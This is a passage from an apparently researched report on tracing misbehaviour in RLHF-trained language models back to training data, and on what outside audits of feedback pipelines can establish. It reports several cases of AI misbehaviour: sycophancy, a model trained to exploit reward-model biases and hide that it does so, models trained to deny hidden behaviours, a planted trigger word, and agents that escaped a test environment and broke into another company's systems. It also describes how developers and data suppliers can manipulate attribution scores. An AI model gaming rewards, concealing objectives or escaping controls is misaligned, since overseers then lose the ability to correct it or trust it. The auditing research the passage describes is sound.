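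The difference can also reverse the conclusion. Rege proves that in a learning problem with only two rounds, replay can make a training event look harmful when its full effect was helpful. Even replay results for every possible sequence of later data are generally not enough to determine the full effect, because it also depends on how the changed learner would alter the probability of each sequence.

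When the learning rate is small, the gap between the two approaches shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided the policy never makes any choice nearly certain or nearly impossible. RLHF often uses small learning rates, but a language model may not meet the condition on the policy, because most complete responses are extremely unlikely.

Rege also says that logged data are enough in principle when the learner affects later data only through its own choices and the probabilities of those choices are known. RLHF with a fixed set of prompts and a frozen reward model seems to meet these conditions. The investigator could then reweight the saved rollouts by how likely the changed policy would have been to generate them. But these ratios multiply. If each of 1,000 rollouts were 1 percent more likely under the changed policy, the combined weight would be about 21,000, so a few sequences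 could dominate the estimate. Iterative RLHF doesn't meet the conditions because the policy also affects the later rewards.

### Attributing one training round at a time

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of future rollouts by examining one training round at a time. It uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that collects a batch of rollouts, updates the policy on it, and then collects another. The batch is fixed within a round, so the researchers can ask how each record in it contributed to that round's update.

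They use two targets, which play the role of the query:

$$f^{\text{action}}(\theta) = \log\pi_\theta(a\mid s), \qquad f^{\text{return}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[\hat A(s,a)\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

For a language model, $s$ is a prompt and $a$ is a response. The action target measures how likely the policy is to give a particular response. The return target, an average over the current batch, stands in for the total reward. The advantage $\hat A$ estimates how much better a response was than the policy's usual result. A record's score is the dot product of the target's gradient and the gradient of the record's training objective. Records with positive scores push the target up.

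Hu and colleagues first applied the method to six standard tasks, including grid navigation, simulated driving and walking. In one grid game, the records with the most harmful scores often had advantage estimates with the wrong sign, so training discouraged moves toward the goal and rewarded moves away from it. To test the scores, they removed the harmful records from a single round and repeated its update. This usually improved the policy, while removing a similar number at random usually made it worse.

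Across the six tasks, filtering the batch in every round reduced the number of rounds needed to match ordinary training by 20 to 67 percent. Removing every record with a negative score was often not the best choice, probably because the effects of records don't simply add up.

Their language model test used GPT-Neo, which has 2.7 billion parameters. The model continued short prompts from a dataset designed to elicit toxic text, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. They adapted the return target to whole responses, and in each of 109 rounds they removed the rollouts with negative scores, which were roughly half of the total.

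| | Ordinary PPO | With filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent calculating influence per round | – | 2.2 s |
| Time spent updating the model per round | 85.6 s | 40.4 s |
| Rounds needed to match ordinary PPO | 100% | 33% |
| Total time needed to match ordinary PPO | 100% | 17% |

The filtered model also reached a higher reward and was less toxic on different prompts, according to a second classifier. These results, averaged over three seeds, are good evidence that the scores can improve a training batch.

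The experiment is weaker evidence about tracing misbehavior. Hu and colleagues describe it as RLHF, but the reward came from an existing classifier, so there were no preference pairs to trace the results back to. Using the return target also means treating the reward as correct. If a reward model favored flattery, filtering for higher return could make the policy flattering sooner. An investigator would need the action target instead, with a flattering response as $a$.

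Examining rounds one at a time also misses how an early rollout changes later ones. Rege describes such methods as approximations that let later training change in response for only a few rounds. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation, because the scores don't predict how the final policy would have turned out without a given record.

Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, scaled up rollout filtering to five language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their target was the loss on a validation set of worked solutions, which doesn't depend on the reward. Filtering produced a statistically significant improvement in 36 of 45 comparisons with SFT and two reinforcement learning algorithms. Among rollouts with correct answers, those with negative scores more often contained faulty or meaningless reasoning, so the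 method can find problems that a reward for correct answers misses. However, the study aimed to improve reasoning, and its training used no preference pairs.

### BehaviorTrace: looking for a planted trigger

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, October 2026) tests whether gradients can identify the rollouts that taught a planted behavior, which was to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". The paper also introduces BehaviorTrace, an open set of tools for running such tests.

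Nautiyal first introduced the association to Qwen2.5-1.5B with a short round of SFT on ten examples, because reinforcement learning can reinforce QZXBT only if the model sometimes produces it. He then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO, an algorithm that generates several responses to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the others. During the first 200 steps, half of the rollouts were eligible for a large bonus, which they received if they contained QZXBT. The rollouts that received the bonus are the known causes of the behavior.

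An earlier, similar experiment by Nautiyal gives good evidence that such a bonus causes the behavior. When Nautiyal removed the rewarded rollouts and retrained the model, the share of test prompts that produced QZXBT fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts changed nothing. Nautiyal gave the bonus throughout training in this earlier experiment, so it is not an exact check on the later one.

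The next test was whether attribution scores ranked the preference examples that caused the misbehavior near the top. If N examples caused it, the table gives the precision of the top N, which is the share of the N top-ranked examples that did.

| Ranking method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the gradient for producing QZXBT | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
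| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Gradient similarity scored more than four times as well as chance, but that doesn't show that it succeeded, because ranking by gradient size (second row) did about as well without using any information about QZXBT. GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all receive the same reward. The bonus made rewards differ within groups, so the steps where it applied tended to have larger gradients.

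The scores had mostly separated steps with an update from steps without one. When Nautiyal compared only the early steps with an update, every method fell to about the level of chance. This was partly inevitable because the experiment recorded one gradient per step, which gave all rollouts in a step the same score, so even a perfect method could have beaten chance by only about 0.11. A baseline that uses only recent rollouts, as Hu and colleagues' framework does, found none of the culprits across the whole run because the bonus had ended at step 200.

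### Fluency and unstable results

Nautiyal also calculated gradients for individual rollouts, using models saved at step 100. These rollouts were newly generated because the training logs didn't contain the original text. Nautiyal tested whether a method could identify which of two responses to the same prompt contained QZXBT.

By then, 82 to 93 percent of responses contained QZXBT. Responses without it had become unusual, so the model gave their words a lower average probability. Ranking responses by that average, which Nautiyal calls fluency, worked at least as well as every gradient method compared on the same responses. On seed 2, fluency had an AUC of 0.724, and the best method that compared gradient directions had 0.669. The gradient scores could therefore have reflected how typical a response was rather than whether it taught the behavior.

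Nautiyal then removed the part of each score that fluency could predict. To reduce the influence of wording, Nautiyal used as the target the difference between the gradients of two sentences identical except for QZXBT. These are the resulting AUCs.

| Ranking method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the gradient | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

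Gradient direction beat chance on two of three seeds. When the seed 1 model generated a new set of responses, the method's AUC on that seed fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which was no longer distinguishable from chance. An investigator with only the first set would have reported that attribution worked. The confidence interval for that set doesn't account for variation between sets of responses or between training runs.

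One result was consistent across the seeds. Nautiyal compared the gradient from the QZXBT tokens alone with two possible targets. The cosine similarity was 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295 when the target came from QZXBT where it occurred in the model's responses, but −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111 when QZXBT was placed at the start of a reply. The target therefore has to come from the context in which the behavior occurs. In a whole response, the many other tokens may obscure this signal.

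Scoring single tokens or short passages is promising, but it isn't yet a method for finding the training examples that caused a misbehavior. Both gradients in the successful comparison concern the same unusual token, so some similarity is unsurprising. Sycophancy isn't marked by a particular token and may involve an entire response.

The study was done by one independent researcher with a limited budget. It covers one small model, one algorithm and one planted word that a simple text search could find. It tested only one attribution method on individual rollouts, so it doesn't show that attribution fails in reinforcement learning generally. But it gives strong reasons to compare any new method with rankings by gradient size and fluency, and to repeat the test with new training runs and newly generated responses.

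### Where an investigator can stop

The easiest option is to trace the behavior only as far as the rollouts. If the developer saved them with their rewards, an investigator can check, without computing gradients, whether flattering rollouts scored higher than honest ones for the same prompts. A consistent advantage shows that the reward encouraged flattery. Without one, the policy may have learned the behavior during SFT or from rewards on other kinds of prompts. To prove that the reward for flattery taught the behavior, the investigator would have to remove that advantage, restart training from an earlier checkpoint, and let the policy generate new rollouts. Even this experiment could not show which preference pairs had shaped the reward.

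Without retraining the policy, an investigator can test whether the suspect pairs affected the reward by removing them, retraining the reward model and rescoring the saved rollouts. If flattery loses its reward advantage, and removing random pairs doesn't have the same effect, the suspect pairs caused at least part of that advantage. The investigator can also have the starting policy generate many responses and compare the ones that the old and new reward models rank highest. But a policy trained with the new reward model would generate different responses, and it might still learn to produce flattering ones that score well.

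To prove that the pairs caused the policy's behavior, the investigator has to remove them, retrain the reward model, and repeat reinforcement learning from the same starting policy. Like any removal test, this needs a random control and repeated runs. In Nautiyal's experiment, three runs with identical settings produced QZXBT on 100, 40 and 70 percent of the test prompts, a standard deviation of 30 points. If a real behavior varied that much, detecting a 10-point change would take about 144 runs per condition, by the formula given earlier.

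## What an audit of a feedback pipeline could establish

OpenAI has published accounts of two faults that it traced to its own training: a burst of sycophancy in GPT-4o in 2025, and a tendency to mention goblins that grew over several later models. Its researchers compared reward signals, reviewed what had changed in training, and looked at where the behavior appeared. OpenAI does not mention scoring individual training examples in either case.

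### How OpenAI traced two faults

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update of April 25, 2025, after which GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes favor agreeable responses.

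This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI reported no training runs with one change left out, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

The case also shows that a feedback pipeline can fail even when every label is correct. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.4 points above a flattering one, while the new signal scores the flattering reply 0.6 points higher. If each signal counts for half, the flattering reply comes out ahead by 0.1 points. Every rating could accurately record what a user liked, so a search for mislabeled examples would find nothing to correct. An investigator would need to know how much weight the developers gave each signal.

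OpenAI also had no measurement that could have served as a query, because no test before the launch tracked sycophancy. Its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good, though some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

The evidence in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is more complete. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent. A strong clue came later from usage data, which showed that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere.

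The researchers then compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other outputs for the same task. In 76.2 percent of the datasets they checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the outputs that mentioned these creatures. This is the comparison of saved rollouts described in the previous section.

The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded outputs contain the word "goblin", later training reuses some of those outputs as SFT data, and the model then produces the word more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin".

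OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had that personality. There is strong evidence that the reward encouraged the habit. But OpenAI has published no pair of training runs that differ only in that reward, so how much of the habit the reward caused is unknown.

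The word was also an easy target, as in Goodfire's goblin test. OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward was based on preference pairs, so there may have been no pairs to trace.

### What an auditor needs

To run a retraining test on someone else's model, an auditor needs the exact preference pairs and labels used in training, after all filtering, with codes identifying which labeler made each judgment and which model wrote each response. The auditor also needs the checkpoints from before and after each stage, the training settings, the order of the data, and enough computing power to train several times. For RLHF, the auditor also needs the reward models, the weight of each reward signal, and the saved rollouts with their scores. In the goblin case, an auditor would also need a record of which model outputs developers reused in later training.

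An outsider with only a public interface has none of this except the computing power they can buy. Open weights provide limited help. Jinesis AI Lab and EuroSafeAI, two groups that use influence functions to study harmful outputs, note that most open-weight models, including Llama and DeepSeek, come without their training data. They also report frequent errors and inaccurate tags in public corpora.

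Each kind of access supports a different finding.

| What the auditor can use | Strongest finding it supports |
|---|---|
| A public interface | How often the model shows the behavior |
| Checkpoints from before and after each stage | Which stage introduced or strengthened it |
| Saved rollouts with their rewards | Whether the reward encouraged it |
| Preference pairs with labeler and source codes | Which pairs and sources to suspect |
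| All of the above, plus the training setup and computing power | Whether changing those data changes the behavior |

The researchers who studied OLMo had nearly everything in the table, along with the evaluation suite that Ai2 publishes.

Preference pairs take up little storage. At 2,000 characters per response, the 520,000 responses in OLMo 3's pairs take up about 1 GB. The labeler codes don't have to reveal anyone's name. When training begins, a developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the dataset, which is a short fingerprint of the file. An auditor could then check that the file hadn't changed since, although the hash wouldn't prove that the developer had trained on it.

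Developers may not offer this much access even after a serious incident. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation conducted after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They were investigating the agents' actions, not their training data, but nobody could carry out a retraining test under these conditions.

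How much access an audit needs depends on its question. In simulated audits, Goyal and colleagues found that more queries helped more than seeing inside the model when estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently. For detecting lies by language models, activations from a single layer made the biggest difference. With that layer and 100 transcripts, the average AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.90 for 3,000 transcripts and no activations, so extra queries nearly made up for the missing access. Extra queries can't make up for missing access in attribution, because many different sets of preference pairs could teach a model the same behavior, and an auditor can't tell from its answers alone which set the developer used.

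### Blind audits with and without training data

In a blind audit, investigators look for a hidden behavior that someone else has deliberately trained into a model. Anthropic ran one with four human teams in 2025. The model had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, for example by adding unnecessary decimal places or recommending movies, and to conceal that it was doing so. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data uncovered the hidden objective, while the team with only API access did not. With so few teams, skill or luck could explain some of the difference. The comparison also can't show how much the data helped, because the successful team had the weights too.

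AI agents have since attempted the same audit. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent succeeded 13 percent of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. A tool for searching the training data by meaning and tools for examining the model's internals were both key to success. Anthropic had also used this exercise to develop the agents, so they may succeed less often on a new problem.

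These results support giving auditors the training data, but they are not evidence for attribution scores. The training data included documents that described the reward model biases outright, so auditors could find the answer by searching for related text, whereas ordinary preference pairs contain no such descriptions.

Auditors can still learn quite a lot without the data. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny it. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behavior in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many pieces of text for the target to continue, raised this to 58 percent. A run counted as a success if any of the investigator's guesses, up to ten, was correct. The tool worked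 mainly on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. Its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned the behavior from example conversations and then been trained more strongly to conceal it.

After naming a behavior, an investigator still has to find its cause. No blind exercise has yet tested whether attribution scores help with that step, but the materials for one exist. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Anthropic's exercise and released it with its training data. They used DPO instead of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, they paired the two responses that exploited the most biases with the two that exploited the fewest. Simple black-box methods failed to reveal the model's objective. To test how much attribution scores help beyond access to the data,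 organizers could give one group of teams the preference pairs with attribution tools, another the pairs with ordinary search, and a third only the model.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose an auditor runs a detector on 260,000 preference pairs, 0.5 percent of which are bad. The detector catches 80 percent of the bad pairs and wrongly flags 10 percent of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
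|---|---|---|---|
| Bad pairs | 1,040 | 260 | 1,300 |
| Good pairs | 25,870 | 232,830 | 258,700 |
| Total | 26,910 | 233,090 | 260,000 |

Only 3.9 percent of the flagged pairs are bad. In general, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of pairs that are bad, $t$ the share of bad pairs the detector catches, and $f$ the share of good pairs it wrongly flags. The false alarm rate matters so much because there are 199 good pairs for every bad one. For half of the flags to be right, it would have to fall from 10 percent to 0.4 percent. For 95 percent of them to be right, it would have to fall to 0.02 percent.

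An auditor cannot tell from the number of flags whether anything is wrong. If the dataset contained no bad pairs, the same detector would flag 26,000 pairs, only 910 fewer than before.

Even a much more cautious detector has this problem. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested an AI agent that looks for harmful fine-tuning jobs, in which a customer uploads data to make a model misbehave. The agent could examine the dataset and the model before and after training. It caught 50 percent of the harmful jobs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless ones. If one job in 200 were harmful, about 20 percent of the jobs it flagged would be harmful.

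A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose human reviewers read all 26,910 flagged pairs, confirm 90 percent of the bad ones and wrongly mark 5 percent of the good ones as bad. Their list would contain 936 bad pairs and about 1,294 good ones, so 42 percent of it would be correct. A second attribution method would help much less if both methods tended to mistake long responses for flattering ones.

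These calculations also depend on "bad" having a clear meaning. An auditor can correctly identify a mislabeled pair that had nothing to do with the misbehavior, and would learn that it was irrelevant only by retraining the model.

### Shortlists, sources and individual people

A list of flagged pairs can still be useful for human review when 96 percent of the flags are wrong. Reading all 26,910 flagged pairs at one a minute would take about 450 hours, while finding the same 1,040 bad pairs by reading at random would take almost 3,500. Reviewers can save more time by starting at the top of the ranking, where Min and colleagues' reviewers found that nearly half of the pairs they checked for length bias were mislabeled. A false alarm does little harm because someone reads each pair before anyone changes it.

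The same flags can be good evidence about a data source, even if most of them are wrong. Suppose all 1,300 bad pairs came from one source that supplied 26,000 pairs. The detector would flag 1,040 bad pairs and 2,470 good ones from that source, or 13.5 percent of what it supplied, compared with 10 percent for other sources. With this many pairs, chance would typically move the figure by only about 0.2 percentage points, so the source would stand out. An auditor could notice this without knowing which flags were right.

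But false alarms may not be spread evenly. A source that handles mostly sensitive requests could have a higher rate of flags even if none of its pairs are bad. The auditor should therefore compare it with other sources on similar prompts, then remove its data and retrain. As a control, the auditor should do the same with a random set of equal size and a similar mix of prompts. Removing whole sources worked well in OLMo 2, although different rankings pointed to different sources. The same approach suits groups of labelers who share an employer or a set of instructions.

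Blaming one person is much harder to justify. Imagine 520 labelers who each judge 500 pairs. One of them makes 20 bad judgments, and the detector flags 16 of these along with 48 good ones, for a total of 64. A labeler with no bad judgments would average 50 flags. But if the other 519 labelers made no bad judgments, about 13 of them would still have 64 or more flags by chance, and an auditor who accused everyone with that many would accuse them along with the guilty labeler.

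Retraining without one labeler's pairs wouldn't settle the question either, because they make up only 0.2 percent of the data. Suppose removing them changed the misbehavior rate by half a percentage point, while the rate normally varied by 5 points between runs. Detecting the difference would take about 1,600 runs per condition, by the formula given earlier.

Even a proven effect wouldn't show that the labeler did anything wrong. The instructions may have asked for supportive answers, or the labeler may have held an unusual but honest opinion. A high number of flags could justify asking the labeler how they understood the task and having other people relabel a sample of their work, but it could not justify a penalty.

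### How to get a convenient answer

Schoenegger and Roth warn that a dishonest investigator could pick the attribution method that supports the claim they want to make about the data, even if other methods had given negative results. Such an investigator could also change the query, since using the opposite validation set almost reversed the ranking in Min and colleagues' tests.

Suppose a dataset has no effect on some behavior, and each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding one. Someone who tries 20 independent combinations of method and query has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one false positive. An honest auditor who keeps trying new queries until one shows an effect runs the same kind of risk.

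A developer that wants to show its data didn't cause a misbehavior has an even easier task. It can choose a weak method, remove a few hundred pairs, retrain once, and report that the misbehavior didn't change. The failed removals described earlier show that such a result doesn't rule out the data as the cause.

Someone who controls training can also manipulate the influence scores. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, assumed that the training data were fixed and the influence scores were calculated correctly, but the person training the model was dishonest. They looked for a model that had nearly the same accuracy as the original but ranked a chosen training example as the most influential. On three image datasets, they succeeded for 64 to 88 percent of the examples they tried, while losing at most 3 percentage points of accuracy. An auditor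 could not detect the manipulation without access to the training process or its logs.

A cruder attack scaled all the model's weights up or down, which changed the influence scores but not the accuracy. Scaling should also affect the influence scores of preference pairs. If someone multiplies every score from a reward model by four, the model still ranks all responses in the same order. But a pair with a margin $m$ of 1 now has a margin of 4, and the factor $\sigma(-m)$ in its gradient falls from 0.27 to 0.02. The curvature changes too, so the effect on the final ranking of pairs by influence depends on the attribution method.

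Inventing scores is riskier for the developer, at least with a simple model. Yadav and colleagues show that an auditor who can supply test examples can catch it without seeing the training data. In a linear model with $d$ features, honest scores for any set of queries form a table that can be written as

$$S = B\,H^{-1}A^\top$$

where each row of $B$ comes from a query and each row of $A$ from a training example. Both have only $d$ columns, so the rank of $S$, the number of its rows that are not combinations of others, is at most $d$. Made-up numbers would usually break this limit once the auditor has asked more than $d$ queries. For a language model the check is impractical. Even with gradients compressed to 65,000 entries, as in Min and colleagues' method, the auditor would need more than 65,000 queries.

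These experiments used linear models with at most about 200,000 parameters, and nobody has shown that the targeted attack works on a large language model. Yadav and colleagues also proved that some examples have scores an attacker can't push to the top, whatever model they train.

The people who supply data can also manipulate attribution. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which data suppliers were paid according to their measured contribution. Suppliers who submitted manipulated data increased their payments by 185 to 643 percent with one attack and by at least 200 percent with another. The first attack works because many attribution methods give high scores to unusual examples.

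Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, found a similar weakness in federated learning, where several organizations train a shared model without exchanging their data. One participant added small batches of synthetic examples, mostly of kinds that were rare or missing in its own data. Its measured contribution rose, the shares of most honest participants fell, and the shared model stayed as accurate as before. A labeling company under investigation would have the opposite aim, to make its data look harmless, and neither study tested that. Still, both results are reasons not to pay or punish suppliers based on scores alone.

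### Safeguards

An auditor can best guard against selective reporting by choosing the query, the attribution method, the number of pairs to remove and the minimum effect size before anyone sees a ranking. The auditor should also publish the results of every planned test, including those that showed no effect. Exploratory searches are still worthwhile, but any cause they suggest needs a new test with new prompts.

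Setting a standard in advance for how often a model must show the behavior also helps. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied such a standard to 13 models from AuditBench before using them. Each model had to show its supposed behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its lead over an ordinary model had to be above 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 passed. Without this check, an auditor could spend weeks looking for the cause of a behavior that the model hardly shows.

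To avoid mistaking noise for a cause, an auditor can remove random examples for comparison and repeat the training with several random seeds. This works only if the auditor chooses the seeds in advance and reports the results for all of them, since a developer could otherwise train twenty models and present the most convenient one. The auditor can also secretly plant subtle examples that cause a known misbehavior and have the developer's team look for them. If the team misses them, its failure to find other causes is weak evidence that there are none.

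None of these measures would expose a model trained to give misleading scores. To detect one, the auditor needs the training logs and should independently repeat at least part of the training. If the developer's model and the repeated run produce very different scores, the difference should be explained, though it could also come from the random seed.

### What current rules and commitments require

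Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The six companies signed an accord with President Trump in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Under the new schedule, each company must also form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that there is no penalty for missing the deadline.

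The companies' commitments are broad. In IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, lists internal risk reviews, mechanisms to detect problems, outside auditors and evaluators, and boards that independently review the auditors' reports. The list does not include data attribution or keeping feedback records. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, so more detail may follow.

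The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the type and origin of their training data, how they selected and cleaned it, and how many data points it contains. Regulators can request this documentation, and providers must also publish a summary of the training content. But the Act does not require attribution, and it does not explicitly require developers to keep individual preference judgments or labeler codes. A developer could probably describe a preference dataset well enough to comply and later delete the records that a retraining test would need.

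US law requires less. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. Goyal and colleagues describe the definition of these incidents as narrow, centered on death, injury and catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face did not qualify, so an update that only makes a model flatter its users probably would not either. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require audits of frontier AI companies.

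For now, an auditor's access to feedback data depends mostly on the contract with the developer. The contract should require the developer to preserve the data as well as share it, and should take effect before training begins, because an auditor who arrives after a public incident cannot recover preference pairs that the developer has already deleted.
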